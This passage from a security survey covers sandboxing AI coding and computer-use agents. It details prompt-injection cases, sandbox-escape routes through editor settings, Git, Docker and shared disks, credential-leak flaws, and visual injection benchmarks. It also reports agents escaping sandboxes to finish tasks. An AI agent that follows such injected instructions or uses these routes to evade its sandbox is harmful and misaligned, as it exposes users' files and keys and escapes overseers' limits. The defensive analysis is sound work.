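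A domain check can work correctly and still allow data theft. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company reported that a hostile file in the workspace could contain instructions and the attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on its list of permitted destinations.

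Anthropic now calls an allowed domain a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also lets an attacker do anything a program can do there. To fix this, it added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects requests without that machine's own session token. The same problem arises with any site where strangers can open accounts. A rule that allows GitHub so the agent can download code may also let it upload code to somebody else's repository.

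Sandboxes and virtual machines matter most when the model doesn't detect an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so there was little sign of an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have helped.

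### Credential injection

A sandbox cannot leak a key that it does not contain, but programs inside may still need to log in. Credential injection gives them the use of a key without a copy. Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls masking, has three steps:

1. The harness gives the command a placeholder in place of the real key.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request, as it would the key.
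3. The proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key if that server may receive it.

If a hostile test sends the placeholder to another server, that server receives a useless string. The user can list the servers that may receive each key. Without such a list, the proxy inserts the key into requests to every allowed domain, so a short list is much safer.

The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder, and Anthropic still labels the decryption setting experimental. If that setting is off, the login fails but the key stays secret. Programs for Amazon's cloud service use the key to sign each request, so the proxy has to calculate a new signature, which it cannot do for some streaming uploads. On Macs, Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead of masking them. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only those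 that the user or an administrator names.

A proxy that parses requests can also limit what the agent does with the account. In Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, Git uses a narrow credential to log in to a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed branch, then adds the real GitHub token. A stolen session could still damage that branch but not the rest of the developer's projects.

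The cloud version of Codex runs a set-up phase that can use secrets and the network to install software. It then deletes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access by default. Deleting the secrets is simpler than using a proxy, but it suits only tasks that need no login after set-up.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

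- Block network connections except to approved destinations. Otherwise an attacker can steal data or control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the workspace. A changed shell profile runs at the next login, and a false copy of a common program such as Python may run outside the sandbox.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. These files can start programs outside the sandbox, and in a shared repository they can affect everyone who clones it.

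The team wants the operating system to enforce the limit on writes because coding agents routinely write and run new programs. It also advises companies to keep a list of sensitive files that no approval prompt can unlock. For other exceptions, it opposes letting one approval cover later actions. Claude Code is less strict, since answering "Yes" for a new domain normally allows that domain for the rest of the session.

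NVIDIA recommends but does not require credential injection, a separate kernel and limits on reading outside the workspace. That ranking is reasonable if egress control works, because a program that reads a key will still have trouble sending it out. However, harnesses routinely send command output to a model provider, so developers with valuable keys should treat the limits on reading as mandatory too.

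### How five agents are set up

The next table compares default limits on shell commands. The entries for Claude Code, Codex and Zed come mainly from their developers' documentation. The Cursor entry draws on Haugland's article, Cohen and Fogel's comparison and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a notice for version 2.0. The Gemini CLI entry comes from the same comparison.

| Agent and date or version | Sandbox | Writes | Reads | Network |
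|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 (2.1.285) | Off until the user enables it | Workspace and a temporary folder | Whole computer | Asks about new domains |
| Codex CLI, June 2026 (0.115 or later) | On | Workspace and temporary folders | No limit listed, but users can exclude paths | Off |
| Gemini CLI, February 2026 | Five ready-made Seatbelt profiles | Depends on the profile | Depends on the profile | Depends on the profile |
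| Cursor, February 2026 (2.0 or later) | On for commands that run automatically | Workspace | Whole computer, except files the user excludes | Off |
| Zed, release 1.14 | On | Project folders, except `.git` | No limit listed | Off |

Sandboxes with similar entries differ in what they cover. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but its file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetch tools but not its editing tool. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

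Claude Code also allows some exceptions to its sandbox. If a required package is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. When a command fails because of a sandbox limit, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the harness approves the request without prompting the user. Bypass mode also allows unknown domains by default. Users can block all of these exceptions, but turning on the sandbox alone gives less protection than the table suggests.

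Products also protect different configuration files. Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only within the workspace. Zed does not even let its agent request write access to `.git`. Claude Code protects a longer list, including shell profiles, editor settings and its own hooks. Cursor's published Seatbelt profile protects most of its settings folder but leaves the subfolders for rules, commands and skills writable. NVIDIA also wants such files protected.

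None of the four published lists includes the instruction files in the main project folder, such as CLAUDE.md. Developers often want the agent to update these files, but hostile text in one would reach the model in every later session. NVIDIA says only a person should edit them.

Willison (2026) complains that developers rarely document sandbox products well enough for users to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Even good documentation can be misread. Cohen and Fogel's table, for instance, lists Claude Code's reads as limited to the current folder, but according to Anthropic's own documentation, commands can read almost everything. Users can test a sandbox more reliably with a harmless probe, by asking the agent to create an empty file in the home folder and to contact a domain they have not approved, then checking that both attempts fail.

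### Do sandboxes reduce approval prompts?

Developers promote sandboxes partly because constant permission prompts make people careless. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not proof of carelessness.

Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor says that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. Neither company has published enough about its method for others to check these figures. The two reductions also measure different things, because Anthropic counts prompts and Cursor counts how often the agent stops.

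A large reduction in approval prompts is plausible, because a sandbox lets the harness approve routine commands automatically. But fewer prompts make an agent safer only if the limits that replace them are sound, since a harness could also eliminate every prompt by approving everything.

### SideKernel: a virtual machine for daily use

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox. Another 35 had never done so, and 21 of them had not considered it. The respondents were a technical group, a third of whom worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true rate of sandbox use to be lower.

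SideKernel tries to make a microVM feel like the Mac's own terminal. One command uses Apple's virtualisation software to start a small Linux system and shares the current folder with that system. A program inside the virtual machine connects it to the developer's terminal and makes its network services available on the Mac. The developer can save installed packages for later sessions. To use a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the agent has to request it, and the developer approves the transfer outside the virtual machine.

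SideKernel's threat model assumes that a hostile agent fully controls the virtual machine. A credential proxy on the Mac keeps the Claude login out of the agent's reach. The only copy of the login that enters the virtual machine does so during the first login, and SideKernel deletes it immediately. A network switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's servers, and turning the block off requires the developer's approval. The exception could matter because the Cowork attack used the same destination. Prasakis does not say whether his proxy rejects an attacker's account key.

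He leaves the shared folder open to damage and, for convenience, also accepts the risk that a malicious service in the virtual machine automatically becomes reachable from the Mac. A stricter design would require approval before opening each service.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests of features such as copying files and keeping installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. SideKernel did better than Docker Sandboxes at sharing files (eight of nine tests, against six) but worse at networking (three of five, against all five). SideKernel cannot allow only chosen domains or show which domains the agent has contacted.

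These scores measure features, and Prasakis reports no start-up times, memory use or slowdown. SideKernel has had no formal security review. It is Prasakis's own product and he designed the tests, although he fixed the pass criteria in advance. The best evidence on speed comes from his survey, in which four of 33 current and former sandbox users complained that their sandbox was slow. The virtual machine runs Linux, so developers cannot use it to test Mac applications.

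### When the agent tests the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached outside systems. Prasakis cites the incident as evidence that powerful agents are hard to confine. Anthropic reports that its models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox therefore has to withstand a capable agent that looks for a way out, even if no attacker is involved.

Developers can't ignore the timing flaw that Zed describes, even though it gives an attacker only a few hundred microseconds, because software can retry until it succeeds. Cursor found that agents kept repeating blocked commands until the harness's error messages identified the restriction responsible. The same information could help an agent find a way around the restriction, which therefore has to hold even when the agent knows exactly what it is.

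Developers should look most closely at the parts they wrote themselves. Anthropic found its virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp dependable, while its own domain-checking proxy failed in the Cowork case. It is also safer to assume that one layer will eventually fail. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running workloads that must not share data in separate virtual machines, limiting network access to approved destinations, and protecting credentials. A program that escaped such a machine would then have fewer secrets to steal and fewer places to send them.

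Isolation also makes the attempt harder to notice. Companies often install security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says these are no substitute for live monitoring. A monitor outside the virtual machine can still record network connections and changes to shared folders.

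Shared folders need particular attention. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reproduced sandbox escapes by four coding agents, and in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used.

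## How can a sandboxed agent still affect the host?

The developer's editor, Git and build tools usually run outside the agent's sandbox and read files the agent writes. If one of those files specifies a program to run, an agent allowed to edit that file can use it to start a program with the developer's full permissions, without breaking any sandbox rule.

Suppose the hostile test from the stranger's repository runs in a sandbox that blocks access to the SSH key and the shell profile, but the test changes a settings file in the workspace. When the developer next opens the project, the editor reads that file and starts the program named in it. This program runs outside the sandbox, so it can read the key. The editor has become a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

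Cohen and colleagues at Pillar argue that a sandbox policy has to cover what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. Developers who check only the agent's own process miss what those outside programs do.

### Seven findings in four agents

Pillar spent several months testing Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a code editor from Google with a built-in agent. In July 2026 it published seven findings and grouped them into four failure modes:

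| What went wrong | Agent | Failure mode | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed every action it did not list | Antigravity | Denylist | Google called the report valid but downgraded it |
| The editor ran a copy of Python that the agent could change | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it |
| The sandbox missed Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
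| The editor ran a hook from the workspace | Cursor | Settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| The editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Antigravity | Settings that act as code | Google called the report valid but downgraded it |
| The harness trusted a Git command by its name | Codex CLI | Command allowlist | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 |
| The agent could give orders to Docker | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Privileged local service | Only Cursor treated it as a flaw to fix |

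Pillar lists no fix from Google, one of the three companies that make the four agents. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* therefore overcounted when it reported that three vendors had patched their products. Google considered the Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. Developers open strangers' repositories every day, so this condition gives them little protection.

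The findings show that each route worked, but they don't measure how often an attacker could use it. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, says he gave the agent direct instructions in his demonstrations because these are easiest to reproduce. He expects the same instructions to work from a README, but that depends on the model. Pillar sells software that monitors what other programs do with an agent's files, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaws were serious.

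### Denylists that lag behind the system

A denylist permits every action it doesn't list. Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac used a Seatbelt profile that worked this way, but its list omitted operating-system features that could start programs outside the sandbox. Whoever maintains such a list has to know every way to start a program, including any that a new version of the system adds, while an agent can try one feature after another until something works.

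The fix is to deny everything by default and then allow what the agent needs. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI already did this on the Mac. Some legitimate tools will fail at first because the allowlist omits a feature they use, but users notice and report these failures. A gap in a denylist produces no error message, so it can stay open until an attacker finds it.

### Workspace settings that act as code

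Four of the seven findings involved files that the agent was allowed to change. For example, Cursor's Python extension looked for installed versions of Python by running them, including the copy in the project's virtual environment, a folder with the project's own Python and packages. The extension ran outside the sandbox, so if the agent changed that copy, the changed version ran outside the sandbox as well.

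Another finding exposed a weakness in lists of protected files. Cursor's sandbox recognised Git's data by its folder path, but Git can keep that data in a folder with a different name. The settings in that folder can name a helper program, which Cursor's Git extension would run.

Claude Code had a related problem before the agent began work. It read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a freshly cloned repository could run without consent. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. This does not protect against files the agent changes later, because by then the user has trusted the folder.

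None of these programs did anything unusual. Project files have long contained instructions for building and testing software, and the tools that run those instructions are built on the assumption that one person wrote them and another probably reviewed them. An agent can write such a file in seconds, and another program may use it before anyone reviews it.

### Allowlists that trust a command's name

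Codex CLI ran some commands without asking the user, including `git show`, which normally just displays a saved change. But some arguments and settings make Git write files or start other programs, and the check that decided which commands could run without approval did not account for them. OpenAI paid a reward for a high-severity flaw and corrected the check.

An earlier flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, shows that even the full text of a command may not be enough to tell what it will do. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, Cursor's allowlist overlooked some commands built into the shell, including ones that set environment variables. Hostile text could lead the agent to change a variable without the user seeing it, so that a harmless command the user had approved behaved differently. Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor fixed it in version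 2.3 by requiring approval for any command it cannot classify, and its documentation now describes the allowlist as "best effort".

Other researchers have found many errors in such checks. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, lists four command-injection flaws each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three in Cursor and two in Gemini CLI. One of the Gemini CLI flaws involved PowerShell, the main Windows shell. The check looked for commands, but a PowerShell line can also start a program by calling a function that doesn't count as a command.

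Another Codex flaw came from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack current products. Zero Day Initiative's advisory ZDI-26-649, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw in how Codex parsed the arguments of Git commands. If the user opened a malicious folder, an attacker could run code with that user's rights. Researchers from Compass Security reported the flaw on 2 June 2026, and OpenAI had issued an update by the time the advisory came out on 10 September. Although the title suggests terminal codes, filtering terminal output would not have helped. A program has to pass each argument as plain data and also reject values that Git could interpret as options.

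Cohen and colleagues want harnesses to judge the whole command, including its arguments, its folder, the settings it will load and its possible side effects. That is hard to do for a program as flexible as Git. A safer design lets the allowlist remove only the approval prompt and still runs the command inside the sandbox, so a mistake in the list does less damage. Some useful commands will then fail, because saving a change writes to Git's own folder and uploading it needs the network.

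### Local services that act for the agent

Docker Desktop's daemon is a background program that starts containers for other programs and can give those containers access to the user's files. Lisichkin found that agents in all three deny-by-default sandboxes could ask this daemon to start a container with access to the user's home folder, because the sandboxes did not control the daemon. The attack needed Docker Desktop on the computer and network access for sandboxed commands.

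He sent nearly the same report to all three vendors. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and did not request a CVE number. It argued that Codex's current permissions block Unix sockets, including Docker's, unless the user allows a specific socket. Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explains the risk.

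OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the block works in every configuration. The block relies on Codex's network proxy, which is off by default, so anyone who enables network access should check that a sandboxed command cannot reach Docker. Google's answer relies more on its users, who have to know that access to Docker amounts to access to most of their files.

### SharedRoot: a whole disk behind a virtual machine

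Even a virtual machine gives little protection if the host shares too much with it. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Cowork's virtual machine received the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". In July, Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw it called SharedRoot. The Hacker News reported that, on Macs, Cowork attached the host's entire disk to the virtual machine with write access. Only root, the administrator account inside the virtual machine, could see the disk, so Anthropic's description was true for the ordinary account that the agent used.

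The attack required root access inside the virtual machine, which it gained through CVE-2026-46331, a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel. The researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent could then read and change files all over the Mac, including login keys, without a permission prompt. It did not have to break Apple's virtualisation software, because the shared disk already gave the virtual machine access to the Mac's files.

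Accomplish AI estimates that the flaw affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. The latest version runs Cowork in the cloud by default, away from the user's disk, but people who run it on their own Mac remain exposed. The Hacker News calls the flaw "patched", which probably refers to this new default.

Accomplish AI recommends several changes inside the virtual machine, such as stricter seccomp rules and no automatic loading of kernel modules. These make it harder to become root, but new kernel flaws that allow it appear regularly. Sharing only the folders that the user has connected is a better fix, because an attacker who becomes root can then read only those folders. If that is not possible, the company suggests attaching the disk as read-only, which would prevent changes but still let the attacker read the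 user's keys.

Anthropic also rejected a report by the security company Armadin about Cowork on Windows. Armadin had found a way to run commands as root in the sandbox and remove its network limits. Anthropic replied that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). This objection is stronger than any that applies to SharedRoot, which started from an ordinary Cowork session.

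### Credentials sent to the wrong server

Credential injection keeps a key out of the sandbox, but the proxy that holds the key must also check where it sends the key. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, runs this kind of proxy on the host. Users can install kits, which are ready-made agent configurations, some from third parties. When a user approved a kit's access to a service such as GitHub, the software recorded which servers could receive the key. On later runs, it checked that the user had approved the service, but not that the servers still matched the recorded ones.

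A kit's author could therefore publish an update that sent the user's real key to another server. The attack required the user to have already approved the service and then to start the changed kit, according to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), which gives a medium severity score of 5.6. Peyton Kennedy, who reported the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, found that a single approval was enough. The log recorded an allowed connection but did not show that the proxy had added a key, as SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains, so it would not have helped much afterwards.

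The Docker sandbox flaw affected 13 services in versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. PCQuest notes that the demonstration used a test key and that the disclosure does not confirm widespread attacks. The new version enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, a login method that doesn't share the user's password. It also ignores approvals that don't specify a destination, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. Users who notice suspicious activity should replace their keys as well as update.

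Keeping the key inside the sandbox would be worse. Daytona, which hosts sandboxes for agents, made this mistake. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that a process in the sandbox held the customer's API credential in memory, and the default setup let any user become root without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential. Daytona fixed the flaw in April 2026, on the day it received the report.

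### Approved domains that carry data out

Data can also leave through a domain that the harness trusts. Without asking the user, Claude Code's web-fetch tool could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anyone can publish files there, and the site counts each file's downloads. Requests that only read files could therefore pass data to the files' owner through the download counts.

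MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2026-54316), says that an attacker first had to get hostile text into the model's input. The data at risk included files, environment variables and command output. The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.0. It affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

The general remedy is to approve particular pages or publishers on a site where strangers can post. This leads to more approval prompts, especially for a developer who tries many models. The default allowlist in Docker Sandboxes has a similar weakness, because it includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services that an agent may never need. Docker advises users to review the list and remove such entries.

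Some traffic may bypass the allowlist entirely. Docker Sandboxes checked web requests against its allowlist but let programs look up any domain name, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). As with Apple's Terminal, the name in a lookup can carry a little data out of the sandbox. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 up to 0.33.0. Applying the same allowlist to name lookups fixes this class of flaw.

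### Treating the workspace as untrusted output

A developer should treat a workspace that an agent has changed like a download from a stranger. The files may be fine, but no program outside the sandbox should run them or apply their settings until someone has checked them. This applies even if the developer wrote most of the project, because one changed setting can affect the host.

Docker's *Security model* recommends reviewing changes before running any modified code. It lists files that run during ordinary work, including Git hooks, editor tasks, build files and the scripts in a JavaScript project's `package.json`. The usual command for viewing changes, `git diff`, does not show hooks because they are inside Git's own folder, so developers have to check that folder separately.

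Carefully reviewing an agent's changes takes time and can still fail. An agent may change dozens of files in one task, and the source code itself will eventually run. Running the tests and the build inside the sandbox too is more reliable, because they then have no more rights than the agent did. This works well for a web server or a command-line tool. It is harder for a Mac application, which a Linux virtual machine cannot run, and for an editor's helper programs, which may need files from elsewhere on the computer.

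#### Read-only settings

A harness can make the files that start programs read-only for the agent. This would have blocked the hook and task files in Pillar's tests if the rule also stopped the agent from creating such files where none existed. The restriction interferes little with fixing a bug, but when the task is to change the build process or add a hook, the developer has to make the change by hand or grant an exception.

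A denylist of protected files can miss some, as Cursor's did. Files like `package.json` are also hard to protect because they contain both scripts and the list of packages that the agent may need to update. Cohen and colleagues propose recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. An editor could then ask for approval only when an agent has changed a setting that starts a program. The editor and the harness would have to share that record, and the agent must not be able to alter it.

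#### Disposable copies

The agent can also work on a copy of the project. In Docker Sandboxes' clone mode, the agent edits its own copy and can read the developer's repository but not change it. The developer then uses Git to fetch the finished changes. Fetching does not transfer hooks, so a hostile hook stays in the copy. A hostile build file can still arrive with the other changes, but it will appear in `git diff`.

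Clone mode also solves a problem with hard links, which are extra names for the same file. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to one outside, an agent with direct access can change the outside file, because the sandbox checks only the path. Docker says its file rules cannot block this.

Working on a copy is less convenient because the developer's editor does not show the agent's changes as they happen, and the sandbox has to be running when the developer fetches them. Deleting the sandbox destroys any changes the developer has not fetched. The connection for fetching changes also needs protection. Until version 0.54.0, clone mode used a local network port that required no login, according to Docker (2026). The new connection accepts only the user's own account, but some Git programs don't work with it. A setting restores the old method, but it exposes the project's history to other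 accounts on the computer.

#### Sharing less

Each shared folder, socket or service gives the agent another route out of the sandbox, so the default should be to share only those the task needs. Cowork lets users attach a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A folder of reference documents can be read-only with almost no loss of function.

Blocking Docker's socket is more disruptive because many developers use containers to run databases and tests. Developers can instead run a separate copy of Docker inside the virtual machine, where it has no access to the host's files, but this uses more memory and disk space.

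Some shared resources are easy to overlook. By default, Docker Sandboxes gives supported agents a shared store of skills that they can all change, so a hostile skill from one sandbox can reach another. It also passes requests from the sandbox to the program that holds the user's SSH keys. Code in the sandbox cannot copy the keys, but it can use them to log in to other machines while the sandbox is running, and only network rules limit which machines it can reach.

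Anthropic's experience with Cowork shows why developers move components back outside the sandbox. At first the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem, but left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some had to reach databases there. Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the loop minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. The tool servers are no longer confined this way, so Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

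#### Credentials tied to destinations

The proxy should store each approval as a combination of key, server and kit, and ask again if any of them changes. It should also log each use of a key. These checks cause little trouble while a kit stays the same, but updates can trigger new prompts. Docker warned users of version 0.54.0 that they might have to confirm existing kit permissions again. About two weeks earlier, version 0.51.0 had stopped inserting custom keys into requests unless the user had named a destination, so older setups failed until their owners fixed them.

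Allowing a key to be sent to only one server doesn't limit what a program can do there with it, so the key should have few permissions. A GitHub key that works for only one project can't expose the others, whichever server receives it. But the developer then has to create and renew more keys.

#### Choosing the protections

Tying keys to destinations and sharing fewer folders make sense for every project because they take little effort after the initial setup. Protecting settings is also a good default, with exceptions for tasks that need them. A disposable copy is worth the inconvenience for a stranger's repository, particularly if the developer also runs its tests there. Direct access to the folder may be acceptable for a project the developer knows well, but the agent can still bring in hostile text from a web page or a new package. In that case, the developer should check any changed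 settings before opening the project in an editor or running a Git command outside the sandbox.

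## How far can an agent trust what it sees on a screen?

A developer can often check an agent's file edits before another program uses them, but a click on "Send" or "Delete" takes effect at once. A computer-use agent chooses its clicks from a screenshot, which doesn't record which program drew a button. The button may also have moved or changed by the time the click arrives.

### From the window to the click

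Suppose a computer-use agent has the stranger's README open in a browser beside the developer's code editor, and it needs to click the editor's "Run tests" button. The table shows how the screenshot reaches the model and how the click gets back to the editor.

| Step | Who can influence the result | Evidence of who drew a region |
|---|---|---|
| Applications draw their windows | Each application, and anyone whose page, message or advert it displays | The application knows its own content |
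| The display server combines the windows | Any program that can open a window or show a notification | The display server knows which window is on top |
| The harness captures the screen | Whichever program is on top at that moment | Only the colours |
| Software shrinks the image | The harness or model provider, and anyone who designed a picture to change as it shrinks | Only the colours, with less detail |
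| The model names coordinates | Everyone whose text or pictures are visible | The model guesses from appearance |
| The operating system sends the click | Any program or page that has changed the screen since the capture | The display server finds the window now at that position |

When the harness captures the screen, it loses the information about what drew each region. A title bar or padlock icon in the image is only pixels, and a web page can draw a convincing copy of either. The model may recognise a fake system dialog inside a browser window, but nothing in the image proves that it is fake.

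The harness can also ask the operating system for a list of open windows. This helps only partly, because a mail program's window contains text from whoever sent the mail. The list can also be incomplete. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) notes that notification banners on GNOME, a common Linux desktop, appear in the screenshot but not in the window list.

Errors can also arise when the model gives screen coordinates. If the harness shrinks a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen to 1280 by 720, it has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5, so (400, 300) becomes (600, 450). Any error in the model's coordinates grows by the same factor. In Xu's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o placed the same "Place Order" button about 50 pixels apart, which is enough to hit a different control on a crowded screen.

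The application normally treats the agent's click as the user's own. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes this as another case of a confused deputy.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Shrinking an image combines neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that looks like leaves or woven cloth at full size can form readable letters in a smaller copy. A model that receives the smaller copy may then read an instruction that the user never saw.

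In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 such images and showed them to four commercial models. They asked each model to describe the image and report any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden instruction in a smaller copy of the image but not at the full size of 512 by 512 pixels. The test compared only models' answers, so a person might still notice the text at full size.

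| Size of the smaller copy, in pixels | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

A harness has little reason to shrink a whole desktop as much as in the top row, because the agent could no longer read it. Shrinking a screen from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide is close to the mildest reduction in the table. The danger is greater for a tool that makes small previews of pictures before a model examines them.

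Zhao and colleagues also put the images on web pages that two agents visited. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%, but each took a related harmful action in about 4%. Each did so in five or six more cases out of 300 than with comparison images, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher success rate, 84.5% across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. Its method repeatedly adjusts the image based on the target model's responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues finished their images before testing them on any target model. An attacker who can practise on the target should do better, but the two studies defined success differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much practice helps.

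Blurring or compressing the image first made almost no difference in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Their own detector, which worked better, compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if the smaller versions consistently contain text that the original lacks. The detector reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the researchers adapted the attack to the detector. It rejected none of 110 harmless images, but it has to examine ten versions of each image, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

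A harness can also save the exact image it sent to the model. Anyone who later investigates an attack can see what the model saw, though saving the image does not stop the attack.

### Pixels or structure?

Many agents can read a description of the interface, either alongside a picture or instead of one. An accessibility tree lists the buttons, text fields and labels on the screen, and applications provide it mainly for tools such as screen readers. Browsers also keep a page's structure as a tree of elements called the DOM. With either tree, the agent can read that a box is ticked instead of working it out from a few pixels.

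The application or website still writes the description. A hostile page can label a button "Cancel" and make it delete something. The description can also contain text that never appears on the screen, like the HTML comments that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. *Not an A11y* (2026) tests this on Android phones by hiding an instruction in accessibility data, where the agent can read it but the user can't see it. A screenshot leaves out such hidden text, but an agent can't tell from a screenshot whether it shows a working button or a picture of one.

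Giving the model the accessibility tree as well as screenshots may help it notice an attack. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that adding the tree substantially reduced successful prompt injections for nearly all the agents tested. This may be because models recognise an injection more easily as text than as part of a picture.

Adding a screenshot to the tree did not have a similar effect in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the injected instruction in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with both. The two findings are compatible, because the tree may contain most of the useful information. But the TRAP comparison covers only one model and one calendar application and is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

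Neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree is reliable enough to override the other, but a mismatch between them is useful evidence. If the screenshot shows a button that is missing from the tree, or the tree contains an instruction that is not visible on the screen, the harness can stop and ask the user. This check works poorly for programs that draw their own controls without describing them in the tree, as some games and remote-desktop windows do.

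### Hostile instructions in plain view

An attacker does not need to hide instructions if nobody is watching the agent. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested visible instructions in 306 cases. They appeared in pop-up adverts on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in ordinary messages on copies of Messenger and an email client. The instructions told the agent, for example, to upload or delete a private file, or to run a command.

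The benchmark reports an attempted rate, the share of cases in which the agent began the attacker's task, and a success rate, the share in which it finished. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human labels on 98 of 100 sample runs for attempts and 95 for completed tasks.

Computer-use agents, which could reach local files and run commands, faced 219 of the cases. Browser-use agents, which work only through a web browser, faced the other 87 cases, in which the private data was in Google Drive. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

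| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser use, range of six models | 73.7–100.0% | 75.4–98.3% | 49.1–96.5% | 16.7–76.7% | 30.0–50.0% |

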